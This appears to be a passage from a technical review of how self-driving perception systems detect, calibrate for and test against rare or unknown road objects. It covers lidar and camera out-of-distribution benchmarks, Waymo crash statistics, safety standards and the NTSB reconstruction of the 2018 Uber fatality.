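| YOLOv8 | mAP50 | 91.0 | 6.1 | 17.8 |
| Evidential version | mAP50 | 86.3 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
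| YOLOv8 | ECE | 3.4 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| Evidential version | ECE | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The calibration error of only 0.1 in severe weather needs very cautious interpretation, because both detectors practically stopped working on MUSES and calibration measures don't count missed objects. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues also warn that their detector tends to be underconfident, which by itself lowers the measured error. They don't state which boxes they included. If they kept many with scores near zero, these alone could explain the tiny error.

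The comparison also favours the evidential version because ordinary YOLOv8 received no post-hoc correction. The nuScenes results suggest that this omission could matter a good deal, as per-class isotonic regression removed 43% of the camera detector's error under corruption and 69% of the lidar detector's. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues think it unlikely to matter much, since corrections fitted on familiar data are known to transfer poorly.

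Their main result concerns the position of the box. YOLOv8 describes each edge of a box as a distribution over 16 possible distances, and the evidential version collects evidence for each distance. They measured how often a wrong detection had higher uncertainty than a correct one, where chance would give 50%. With the same uncertainty measure for both detectors, the evidential version reached 94% on KITTI and 98% on both MUSES and nuScenes. Ordinary YOLOv8 reached 79% on KITTI, 83% on MUSES and 88% on nuScenes.

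Both detectors were better at identifying their own errors outside KITTI, which suggests that the errors there were partly easier to spot. The difference between the two detectors is still large, though it comes from a single training run of each. A vehicle could use this kind of uncertainty to decide which boxes to distrust, but ranking boxes by uncertainty doesn't give the probability that a given box is right. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues found that class uncertainty was less robust and performed worse when they artificially corrupted the images. Class uncertainty is what matters for an object that is easy to locate but hard to name, such as a police car that looks like any other car.

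## Can a perception system recognise that an object is unknown?

A detector trained on ten classes, none of them wheelchairs, can't label a wheelchair correctly, however well its scores are calibrated. It could still warn the planner that the object belongs to none of the ten. This task, called out-of-distribution detection, differs from calibration because the system only has to rank unknown objects above known ones by an unfamiliarity score, which doesn't need to be a probability.

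Suppose two detectors report the same 100 objects. Ninety belong to known classes and get the right label, and ten are unknown, so any label is wrong. The first detector gives every known object a confidence of 0.95 and every unknown one 0.85. A threshold of 0.9 separates them perfectly, but the detector is badly calibrated, because none of the detections scored 0.85 is correct. Its D-ECE is 0.9 · 0.05 + 0.1 · 0.85 = 0.13. The second detector gives all 100 objects a confidence of 0.9. It is perfectly calibrated, since 90% of its labels are right, but no threshold on its scores can separate the unknown objects from the known ones.

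Oksuz and colleagues tested a real detector that behaved like the first one. Their Faster R-CNN separated familiar from unfamiliar photographs well but was poorly calibrated, with a LaECE (a calibration error that also counts box position) of 43.3. Post-hoc calibration that uses only the confidence score can't help the second detector, because equal scores stay equal after correction.

Researchers mostly use three measures of this ranking:

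- AUROC is the chance that a random unknown object looks more unfamiliar to the system than a random known one. Guessing gives 50%.
- Average precision (AP) works as it does for detection, except that "unknown" is now the class to find.
- The false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) uses the threshold at which the system catches 95% of the unknown objects. It is the share of known objects that the system wrongly flags at that threshold.

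When unknown objects are very rare, AUROC can look excellent even if most of the system's warnings are wrong. AP reflects this problem much better. Suppose a lidar scan has 100,000 points on known things and 100 on an unknown object. With an FPR95 of 3.3%, the system flags 95 of the unknown points and 3,300 known ones, so fewer than 3% of its warnings are right.

### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

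The simplest unfamiliarity score is 1 minus the highest softmax probability. It relies on the classifier being less confident about unfamiliar objects. But softmax depends only on the differences between a network's outputs. Outputs of 8, 2 and 2 for three classes give a top probability of 0.995, and so do outputs of 4, −2 and −2, although the second object produced a much weaker response.

The energy score keeps this information. For outputs f₁ to f_K, it is

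E = −ln(e^f₁ + … + e^f_K)

The first object has an energy of about −8 and the second about −4. Higher energy means an object is less familiar, so the second looks more likely to be unknown.

A third option is to measure how far an object's feature vector lies from those of the known classes. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, accounts for how widely a class normally varies in each direction. Density-aware calibration corrects confidence scores using a similar idea.

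The fourth compares the object with text. Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026), in *ALOOD*, applied this to the lidar detector CenterPoint. They froze the detector and trained a few small layers to turn an object's lidar features into a vector that matches CLIP's text vector for a description of it, such as "This object is a pedestrian", sometimes with its position and size. All the training objects belong to known classes. In use, the system compares each new object with the stored text vectors of the known classes and computes

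familiarity = ‖v‖ · (highest cosine similarity to a known class)

where v is the object's vector. An object with low familiarity counts as unknown. The length ‖v‖ turned out to matter, because the scores of known and unknown objects overlapped heavily without it. TFA's cosine classifier deliberately ignores length, so it may discard a useful sign of unfamiliarity.

Kösel and colleagues tested these scores on the nine nuScenes classes that the official benchmark ignores, such as strollers and police vehicles. They used two versions of CenterPoint, one that divides space into small cells and one that divides it into vertical columns. In the table, "accepted" is the share of unknown objects that pass as known when the threshold is set to keep 95% of known objects. The paper also calls this FPR-95, but it is the reverse of the measure above.

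| Score | Accepted, cells | AP, cells | Accepted, columns | AP, columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 44.6 | 13.7 | 46.0 | 19.3 |
| Highest raw output | 55.9 | 10.0 | 66.9 | 11.2 |
| Energy | 73.8 | 5.3 | 89.2 | 5.7 |
| Classifier trained on rescaled known objects | 37.0 | 24.7 | 66.7 | 10.2 |
| ALOOD | 37.3 | 21.5 | 38.8 | 24.7 |

Energy did worst in both versions despite its theoretical advantage over softmax. Training a classifier on artificially enlarged or shrunken objects worked well with one version and badly with the other, while ALOOD did about equally well with both. Even so, more than a third of the unknown objects passed as known. ALOOD also checks only the boxes that CenterPoint reports, so it can't flag a stroller that the detector has suppressed as background.

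### Road hazards in lidar data

The STU (Spotting the Unexpected) benchmark uses objects more like the hazards a vehicle might hit. It has 72 drives recorded with a 128-beam lidar. Some contain objects that happened to be on the road, and others contain objects that researchers put there, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. The system scores every laser point, then groups the flagged points into objects.

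In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report a point-level AP of 61.31 on the hidden test set. They describe this as more than ten times the previous best, but they compare it with an ensemble that scored 5.17 and leave out the 10.17 that the same group reached a few months earlier in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025). The improvement over that result is sixfold, which is still very large.

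The table shows the test results. An object counts as found if the flagged points overlap it by more than 50%. The last column is calculated from the published recall and recognition quality, a measure that combines missed objects and false alarms.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | Point AP | Objects found, % | False alarms per 100 real objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw output | 84.5 | 81.5 | 0.95 | 26.1 | about 2,300 |
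| Ensemble | 86.7 | 58.1 | 5.17 | 16.8 | about 200 |
| Relative Energy Learning | 96.3 | 21.7 | 10.17 | 34.0 | about 450 |
| Neural Distribution Prior | 99.3 | 3.3 | 61.31 | 25.6 | about 38 |

The new method's main advantage is far fewer false alarms, but it finds only about a quarter of the objects, fewer than its predecessor. Some of the objects counted as missed probably have a few flagged points, which might be enough for a vehicle to slow down. Recall on the validation set was almost twice as high, at 50.5%, so performance seems to depend a lot on the particular drives and objects.

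### How the two lidar methods work

Both methods give the network two outputs per known class, one for the class and one against it. Let K be the sum of e^f over the outputs for the known classes, and U the same sum over the outputs against them. Relative Energy Learning scores each point by

ln(U / K)

This is positive when the evidence against the known classes outweighs the evidence for them. The best version of the Neural Distribution Prior uses

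w · ln(1 + U / K)

where w is a learned weight. Without w, the two formulas rank points identically, because both rise whenever U / K rises.

The weight is meant to correct a bias between classes. In SemanticKITTI, a lidar dataset with a class label for every point, vegetation makes up more than a quarter of all points, while cyclists and pedestrians are often below 1%. A network trained on such data responds differently to common and rare classes, so a raw score that indicates an unknown object for one class can be normal for another, such as cyclists. The method therefore learns a table with one row of 16 numbers per class, which represents the network's typical outputs for that class. It computes w by comparing each point's outputs with all the rows. The weight is at least 1, so it can raise a point's score but not lower it. For example, if U / K is 0.25, the unweighted score is 0.22,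 and a weight of 3 raises it to 0.67.

Li and colleagues found that this weight raised AP on the validation set from 58.7 to 74.2. Relative Energy Learning scored 10.7 on the same set, so most of the improvement over that older method must come from other changes, probably in training.

Both methods create artificial unknown objects by deforming the road surface. The older one takes a round patch of road points, pulls it towards the sensor and lifts the points by random amounts. The newer one raises the road only where Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern from computer graphics, is highest, which produces bumps with more varied shapes.

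Performance also depends heavily on how training treats unlabelled objects such as rubbish bins and parking meters. Treating them all as reliable examples of unknown objects gave an AP of 2.1, or 11.0 with the artificial bumps added. Training on the bumps alone gave 67.1. The full method uses both, but gives the unlabelled objects a target of 0.9 instead of 1 so that the network doesn't memorise what bins look like.

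A detector trained this way may partly be learning to find things that stick up from the road. That would help it find debris, but would be little evidence that it can recognise an unfamiliar vehicle. On SemanticKITTI, where the "unknown" objects are leftover dataset classes, the gap between the two methods is small (70.1 against 67.3).

Learning to flag unknown objects can also make a system worse at recognising known ones. On SemanticKITTI, average quality over the known classes fell only from 60.7 to 59.4, but quality for motorcyclists, a very rare class, fell from 25.0 to 0. The paper describes its scores as better calibrated, but it reports only measures of ranking and segmentation, so we don't know whether the scores match actual probabilities.

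### Camera results

Camera methods have reached high scores on several benchmarks, but the best method varies by benchmark. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) compares recent methods that mark unexpected objects pixel by pixel. The table shows AP on two tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark with hidden labels, and on two other datasets.

| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Lost & Found |
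|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 96.3 | 93.2 | 88.5 | 74.8 |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.9 | 95.3 | 90.2 | – |
| PixOOD | 68.9 | 88.9 | 96.4 | 93.6 |
| LARAD | 96.6 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 77.8 |

PixOOD is far ahead on Lost & Found, which has many tiny obstacles, and far behind on the anomaly track. A team that looked at only one of these benchmarks could easily pick a method that does badly on its own roads. Comparing features with text also helps on Lost & Found, where *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) raised the AP of an older method, Mask2Anomaly, from 46.0 to 69.5.

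LARAD is designed to detect familiar objects in the wrong place, such as a rubbish bin in the driving lane. Many camera methods train on street scenes with foreign objects pasted in, so they can learn to look for unusual textures instead of objects that don't belong on the road. A bin's texture is ordinary. Mu and colleagues therefore cut objects out of the background of Cityscapes images and pasted them onto the road, then removed implausible results by hand, which left more than 6,000 training images. They accept that relying on scene layout makes the method less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles. The benchmark scores don't separate misplaced familiar objects from new ones, so they don't show how much the approach helps with objects like bins.

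### Why whole images are easier

These specialised methods seem unnecessary if Oksuz and colleagues are right that ordinary object detectors are "inherently strong" at spotting unfamiliar inputs. They computed a whole image's uncertainty by averaging 1 minus the confidence score over its three most confident detections. With detectors trained on nuImages, this measure separated ordinary driving images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 97.3% to 97.6%, without any extra training.

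The unfamiliar images in this test contained none of the classes the detector was trained to detect. Many were photographs of plants and animals or close-ups of house numbers. A driving detector finds no cars or pedestrians in such pictures, so all its scores are low. Oksuz and colleagues explain that training includes up to about a thousand times as many background regions as regions with objects, which keeps the classifier from being confident about everything.

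Unfamiliar images are harder to recognise as unfamiliar when they resemble the training images. For a Faster R-CNN trained on everyday photographs, AUROC was 99.8% on images of house numbers but 83.7% on other everyday photographs that contained none of its training classes.

On a road, an unknown object usually appears among known ones. Suppose a camera image shows an armchair lying in the lane and three cars, which the detector scores at 0.95, 0.93 and 0.92. If the detector misses the armchair, the average uncertainty is 0.07, the same as it would be without the armchair. A detector can therefore get excellent results on the image-level test and still miss the armchair. Training on background improves results on that test but makes this kind of miss more likely, because the detector learns to ignore everything outside its class list and will tend to ignore the armchair too.

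Oksuz and colleagues chose to test on whole images because they consider object-level tests poorly defined. A supposedly unknown object may have appeared in the training images as unlabelled background, and nobody can rule this out without labelling every pixel. The newer benchmarks reduce this problem but don't remove it. Kösel and colleagues trained only on scenes without any of the nine unknown classes, and STU excludes ambiguous objects such as rubbish bins from its evaluation.

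Image-level rejection could still be useful if a camera is blocked or the vehicle is somewhere completely unlike its training data. Oksuz and colleagues built detectors that could reject an image and also corrected their confidence scores. To set the rejection threshold, they blacked out the labelled objects in familiar images instead of using truly unfamiliar ones. The driving version of Faster R-CNN scored 91.0 out of 100 for accepting and rejecting the right images, but only 43.0 overall. The overall score also covers accuracy and calibration on another driving dataset, with and without image corruption, and the detector did much worse on those measures.

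### Avoiding an object without naming it

A vehicle can avoid an armchair without identifying it. One fallback is an occupancy map, which divides the surrounding space into cells and estimates whether each is free or occupied. This needs no list of object classes, but it must distinguish objects from the ground. In one STU scene, an ordinary lidar model labelled the points on an armchair as "road", and a planner that treats road points as free space would not steer around it.

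The other fallback is to estimate motion, which Peri considers more important than an object's category in an evasive manoeuvre. Scene flow methods compare two successive lidar scans and predict how far each point has moved in 3D. If something is crossing the lane at 5 metres per second, the planner can work out where it will be in a second without knowing whether it is a deer or a shopping cart.

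Motion also seems to transfer between datasets better than class labels do. Training a lidar detector on several datasets together often makes it worse, partly because the datasets define classes differently. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UniFlow*, found the opposite for scene flow. They trained existing models on Argoverse 2, Waymo and nuScenes together, changing only the data and some simple augmentation, such as randomly dropping laser beams. This reduced the error by 5.1% on Waymo and 35.2% on nuScenes compared with the best earlier results. They also tested on two unseen datasets, where the error was lower than that of models trained on a single dataset, by 30.1% on data from a truck on highways and 22.5% on data from a different type of lidar. On Argoverse 2, however, the strongest model got slightly worse.

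The main error measure divides the motion error by the object's speed, so 0.1 means that the model misses 10% of the motion. On Waymo, the best combined model had an error of 0.065 for cars and 0.403 for pedestrians. That is about 0.9 metres per second for a car at 50 km/h, and about 0.6 for someone walking at 1.4 metres per second. The absolute error for pedestrians is smaller, but it could easily hide whether a person is slowing down at the kerb or about to step out. Training on more data barely reduced the pedestrian error, which was 0.407 before.

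These results don't yet show that scene flow works on unknown objects. The models learned from labelled boxes and tracks of known road users, and the published errors are mostly for cars, pedestrians and other familiar groups. The models also remove ground points before estimating motion, which might remove very low debris. A parked car, a wall and an armchair in the lane all have zero motion, so the vehicle also needs an occupancy map.

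### When the category still matters

Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, go further and replace the class list with two labels, "harmful" and "harmless". They define a danger zone in front of the vehicle that turns with the steering angle and has a length of

2 · speed + minimum safe distance

with speed in metres per second. At 50 km/h, the zone reaches about 28 metres beyond the minimum distance. An object is harmful if enough of its base lies inside the zone. They trained a detector on simulated camera and lidar data to predict this label for any object, including kinds it hadn't trained on.

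Taha and colleagues acknowledge that harm also depends on what the object is, and call their rule a simplified first step. The rule classes a plastic bag in the lane as harmful and a child standing just outside the zone as harmless. A human driver would probably drive over the bag, because braking hard could cause a rear-end collision, but would slow down for the child, who may run into the road. A system that uses only position and current motion can't distinguish the child from a post of the same height.

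An ambulance may move exactly like a delivery van, and a vehicle that knows only its position and speed can avoid hitting it. But other drivers also have to make way for an ambulance on an emergency call, often before there is any risk of a collision.

Peri's argument is compatible with this because it concerns evasive manoeuvres. Elsewhere in his thesis, he argues that vehicles should detect rare classes because these can affect how the vehicle should behave. In the last second before a collision, it may be enough to know that something solid is in the way and where it is going. With five or ten seconds left, the vehicle can slow down, change lanes or make way, and the right choice often depends on what the object is.

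## What do controlled tests leave out?

Almost all the results so far come from datasets, where researchers choose which objects to test and what counts as a mistake. A vehicle on a public road will also encounter objects they left out. Simulations, test tracks and the crash records of driverless taxis fill some of these gaps, but none of them measures how well a vehicle handles a particular rare object.

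### How a benchmark gets its objects

For their few-shot lidar test, Liu and colleagues considered the nine nuScenes classes that the official benchmark ignores. They dropped five of them.

| Dropped class | Objects in nuScenes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 2 | Too few objects |
| Wheelchair | 18 | Too few objects |
| Personal mobility device, such as a scooter or skateboard | 24 | Too few laser points |
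| Animal | 52 | Too varied: cats, rats, dogs, birds |
| Debris | 164 | Too varied: rubbish bags, temporary signs, branches |

Each decision is reasonable. Training on ten wheelchairs would leave only eight for testing, and Liu and colleagues wanted more test objects than training objects. Most of the laser points in the box around a scooter rider come from the person, so the detector gets little information about the scooter. Rats and large dogs share hardly any shape that a detector could learn from ten colourless point clouds.

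Classes that are hard to test are often hard for a vehicle to recognise too. A branch on the road is just as hard to recognise when the benchmark has no debris class. The mAP of 6.7 for the few-shot classes averages only the four that seemed learnable, and the other five would probably have scored lower.

One of the four few-shot classes, "pushable-pullable" objects, isn't rare. nuScenes contains 1,684 of them, more than trailers (1,114) or motorcycles (748), which both count as common classes. It is a few-shot class only because Liu and colleagues trained on ten of these objects and withheld the rest.

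When Liu and colleagues rebuilt the validation set with objects from the training part, they preferred clearly visible ones. The table shows the share of validation frames in which at most 40% of the object is visible, calculated from their counts.

| Class | Official validation set | Rebuilt validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Stroller | 54% | 43% |
| Police vehicle | 10% | 10% |
| Pushable-pullable | 26% | 13% |
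| Bicycle rack | 19% | 6% |

This choice is defensible too, since a test made up mostly of hidden strollers would measure how well the detector handles hidden objects in general. But strollers on real pavements are often behind parked cars, and strollers that are mostly hidden make up a smaller share of the rebuilt set. The test also counted bicycle racks only up to 30 metres away and strollers only up to 40, a distance a car covers in 2.9 seconds at 50 km/h.

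Another drawback of the moved objects is that CenterPoint had apparently already trained on the scenes they came from and learned to treat the objects as background. This could have lowered the scores, or familiar surroundings could have raised them.

### Frames and encounters

These tests score a detector frame by frame, but a driver or pedestrian cares about the whole encounter, from when an object comes into view until the vehicle has passed it. The two police vehicles in the official validation set appear in 73 frames. A detector that finds one of them in every frame and never finds the other could have a recall of about 50%, as could a detector that finds both in every second frame. A tracker can fill in the frames that the second detector misses, but the first detector misses one police vehicle for the entire encounter.

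Seeing an object in many frames helps a lot if the detector's errors are independent between frames. Suppose a detector finds a stroller in 30% of frames and has 20 frames to find it. If the errors are independent, it misses the stroller in all 20 with a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. But if it finds 30% of strollers in every frame and the other 70% in none because of their unusual shape, it misses 70% of strollers completely, with the same per-frame recall. Real detectors are somewhere in between, and recall alone doesn't show where.

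Additional sensors have the same limitation. If a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of strollers independently, both miss the same stroller 1% of the time. If their misses share a cause, such as a parked van that hides the stroller from both or a lack of strollers in both detectors' training data, that share can be close to 10%.

Frame scores also give most weight to slow encounters. A car that waits beside a stroller for a whole 20-second nuScenes scene contributes 40 labelled frames. A car that approaches one from 40 metres away at 50 km/h contributes about six, although a mistake is far more dangerous there. If that car first detects the stroller at 15 metres, the detection counts as a success in that frame but comes too late, because at that speed the car needs about 23 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay and firm braking at 6 m/s².

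A low false alarm rate per frame is misleading, because at ten frames per second, one false alarm in every 10,000 frames means 3.6 false alarms per hour of driving.

A more useful test would record whether the detector found each object early enough for the vehicle to stop. The sample size would then be the number of objects, and the official validation set has eight strollers.

### How many encounters are enough?

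Suppose a vehicle fails in a share p of its encounters with strollers. The chance that it gets through n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / p for small p.

After n encounters without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This limit is one-sided, so it is slightly tighter than the two-sided intervals used above for calibration. The mileage in the next table assumes that a vehicle encounters the object once every 50,000 miles, a rate invented for illustration.

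| Failure rate to rule out | Encounters without a failure | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1.5 million |
| 1% | 299 | 15 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 million |

A single failure raises the requirement for the 1% limit to about 470 encounters, or almost 24 million miles. For an object ten times as rare, every mileage figure is ten times as high.

Like calibration data, the encounters have to be independent and resemble those the vehicle will have later, so 300 strollers in sunny Phoenix would provide little evidence about strollers in snow.

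Strictly, the count starts again whenever the team changes the software. The team can avoid this for the detector alone by keeping the recordings and running each new version on them. Cars with human drivers can collect the recordings too. But a recording can't show how other road users would have reacted if the vehicle had braked earlier, so replaying it doesn't test the whole vehicle.

### Simulation and test tracks

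Simulation makes rare events cheap. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. They made the simulated drivers behave dangerously much more often than real ones and corrected for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling:

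crash rate = (1 / n) · Σ (p / q)

Here n is the number of simulated miles, and the sum runs over all crashes. For each crash, p is the probability in ordinary traffic of the events that led to it, and q is their probability in the simulation. If simulated drivers run red lights a thousand times as often as real drivers do, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

About 3,500 laps were enough to estimate a crash rate of one per 330 miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate. The tests also exposed a fault that left the vehicle stuck in a roundabout after another car encroached slightly. Autoware's developers then fixed it, but such faults are hard to find with a fixed list of scenarios because they depend on the exact positions of both cars.

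The simulated traffic matches real traffic well by one measure, the crash rate. With only simulated human drivers, it produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. But importance sampling can only make an event more frequent if the simulation already contains it. If nobody has modelled a wheelchair, its probability is zero under both the original distribution p and the sampling distribution q, so no wheelchair will appear however many laps are run.

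These tests leave out perception. Liu, Wang and colleagues gave Autoware the true position of every object, so it never had to detect anything. It still failed 8 of 14 basic driving tests and hit pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk in 79% of runs. Detecting a rare object is therefore only part of avoiding it. A system that does well in such a simulation could still fail on a real road because it doesn't detect a stroller.

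Some evidence suggests that the simulated results transfer to a real car. When the researchers ran Autoware on a real Lincoln on the physical track, surrounded by virtual traffic, they saw crashes similar to the simulated ones. They bypassed perception in this test too, so it supports only the simulation of driving decisions and vehicle movement.

Researchers can also test the whole vehicle on a track. The same study put a Tesla with Full Self-Driving through ten cases, five with a dummy car turning left across its path and five with a dummy child crossing the road. Using only its own sensors, the Tesla passed all ten. By the exact version of the rule of three, ten passes rule out only failure rates above 26%. The Tesla was also driving at only about 20 mph, and pedestrians are a common object class. Liu, Wang and colleagues present these runs as a demonstration of the method.

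Generated images could bring rare objects into perception tests. Pasted traffic cones worked nearly as well as real ones for training, but testing requires evidence that a detector that does better on generated wheelchairs also does better on real ones. Checking this takes many examples of real wheelchairs, which are missing. Video generators also lack examples of rare objects.

Liu, Wang and colleagues consider sensor simulation and generative "world models" promising, but they call the gap between simulation and reality one of the most significant challenges.

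### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Driverless taxis provide evidence from real roads, with real sensors and whatever objects turn up. Nearly all of this evidence is about Waymo, which operates in several US cities, because few other companies publish their mileage.

The newest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a driver. eWeek summarizes its main results in *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. *Rise of the machines* (2026) is an independent study that has not yet been peer reviewed. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's website has the most recent figures.

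| Source | Driverless miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates* | 56.7 million | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes |
| Teoh and colleagues | about 50 million, to December 2024 | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 93% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries |

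Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Studies with different data and methods, including one by an institute outside the company, all find large reductions, so the results would be hard to dismiss.

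The totals are still nearly useless for judging safety around one rare object. Human drivers would have had about 93 pedestrian crashes with injuries over Waymo's 271 million miles, and Waymo had 7. If one in a hundred such crashes involved a stroller or wheelchair (another invented figure), human drivers would have had about one, and a fleet three times as dangerous around them would have had about three. Even if all three were added to Waymo's 7, the total of 10 would still be 89% below the human figure.

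Dividing crash data into smaller groups quickly leaves too few crashes in each to interpret. The 68% reduction that Teoh and colleagues found is based on 64 crashes, and its 95% interval runs from 60% to 75%. Only one of the 64 involved a pedestrian, so the rate for pedestrians could be between 0.03 and 1.69 times the human rate. For cyclists, with three crashes, it could be between 0.4 and 3.7 times the human rate. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to report deaths separately, and that dividing the data more finely weakens the conclusions.

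Teoh and colleagues excluded 76 of 977 incidents as "not a crash", including cases where the vehicle ran over small road debris. This makes the comparison fair, because human drivers don't report such events either, but it removes incidents in which the vehicle may have failed to recognise an object. Injury counts generally leave out animals as well, so they presumably don't include the small dog hit by a Waymo car in eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*. Debris and animals are also two of the classes missing from the few-shot lidar test.

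The reports also don't reliably describe what the vehicle failed to recognise. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to sort the written descriptions of 2,450 incidents from all the companies that report to NHTSA. In at least 18% of the crashes where an airbag deployed, the company's description didn't mention it. Descriptions may also omit that the object in the road was unusual.

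Fleet figures also measure much more than the detector's performance. A Waymo vehicle can request help from a remote employee in uncommon situations, so a good result may partly reflect that help. The published comparison covers only surface streets in cities with hardly any snow, and it combines many software versions.

Waymo could probably answer the question about strollers from its own recordings. At the invented rate of one encounter per 50,000 miles, its vehicles would have had about 5,400 encounters by June 2026, far more than the 300 needed for a limit of 1%. But the public data list crashes, so nobody outside the company can count the encounters that went well.

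### Safety standards and the UN regulation

ISO 26262 is the standard for hazards caused by parts that break. But a detector can miss a wheelchair while working as designed, because the design isn't good enough. ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality, covers this kind of hazard. It sorts scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The aim is to make both hazardous groups acceptably small by fixing known hazards and searching for unknown ones through analysis and varied testing.

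Once a team writes "wheelchair at dusk" on its list, the scenario moves from unknown to known, and the team can test it. Unknown scenarios are harder to address because the team can't count them. It has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable based on how often it still finds new hazards in testing. This requires many miles of driving, for the same reason as in the table above.

UL 4600 instead requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. It doesn't set a number of test miles or a passing score on strollers. The standard contains long lists of hazards that the argument has to address, and it calls for the company to keep checking its assumptions after launch. If vehicles keep meeting objects that the safety case didn't cover, the company has to revise it.

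ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies similar ideas to machine learning. It calls for checking whether the training and test data cover the conditions of use, and how the system handles inputs unlike its training data. Such a review should reveal, for example, that a validation set contains no wheelchairs.

ISO 21448 explicitly includes unknown scenarios, and UL 4600 evaluates the company's argument that its vehicle is safe instead of a fixed set of tests. Liu, Wang and colleagues are therefore too broad in criticizing all these standards for relying on predetermined scenarios, which is one reason they consider the standards inadequate for driverless vehicles. A more serious weakness of ISO 21448 and UL 4600 is that both depend on how thoroughly the company looks for hazards and how critically someone else reviews the result.

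The United Nations now takes a similar approach. On 24 June 2026, its vehicle standards forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers need a safety case and a safety management system. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* adds that the rules call for simulation, track and real-world tests, and for monitoring after deployment. The regulation, number 185, covers cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Countries normally have six months to object to a new UN regulation, so this one was presumably not yet in force in early October 2026.

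The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating them as "definitive validation" of the technology. For rare objects, much will depend on the monitoring. Crashes and hard braking leave a record that a company can report. If a vehicle fails to detect a wheelchair but happens to pass it at a safe distance, the failure goes unnoticed unless someone searches the recordings for wheelchairs.

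## What do crashes and recalls show about unfamiliar objects on public roads?

Official documents on individual cases sometimes show how a vehicle interpreted the object in front of it, which crash totals don't. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes and publishes data the vehicle recorded. The regulator NHTSA can also open investigations, and companies must file a recall report with it when they find a safety defect. Driverless taxi companies own their cars, so most of their recalls are for software updates the companies have already installed.

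A driving system can fail at four stages. In a detection fault, it misses an object; in a classification fault, it assigns the object to the wrong class; in a motion prediction fault, it predicts the object's movement incorrectly; and in a planning fault, it selects the wrong action despite a roughly correct estimate of the object. In most of the well-documented cases, the vehicle detected the object and failed at a later stage.

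### A woman pushing a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental Uber driving system hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 metres away. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct what happened between detection and impact.

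| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
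| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the system discarded the earlier positions and treated the woman as a new object. She then appeared to be standing still or, if the class stayed the same a little longer, travelling along the next lane. The system detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact.

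Correct classification alone might not have saved the pedestrian. Uber's system did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's speed if the classification stayed the same for long enough.

If the system had kept her earlier positions, it might have stopped in time even with the wrong class. It could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² per second. From 44.6 mph, stopping within these limits takes about 42 metres, so the car had to start braking roughly 2.2 seconds before the impact. The system classified her as a bicycle at 2.6 seconds, after its sensors had tracked her across the road for three seconds. That leaves a margin of about 0.4 seconds, and this estimate ignores processing time.

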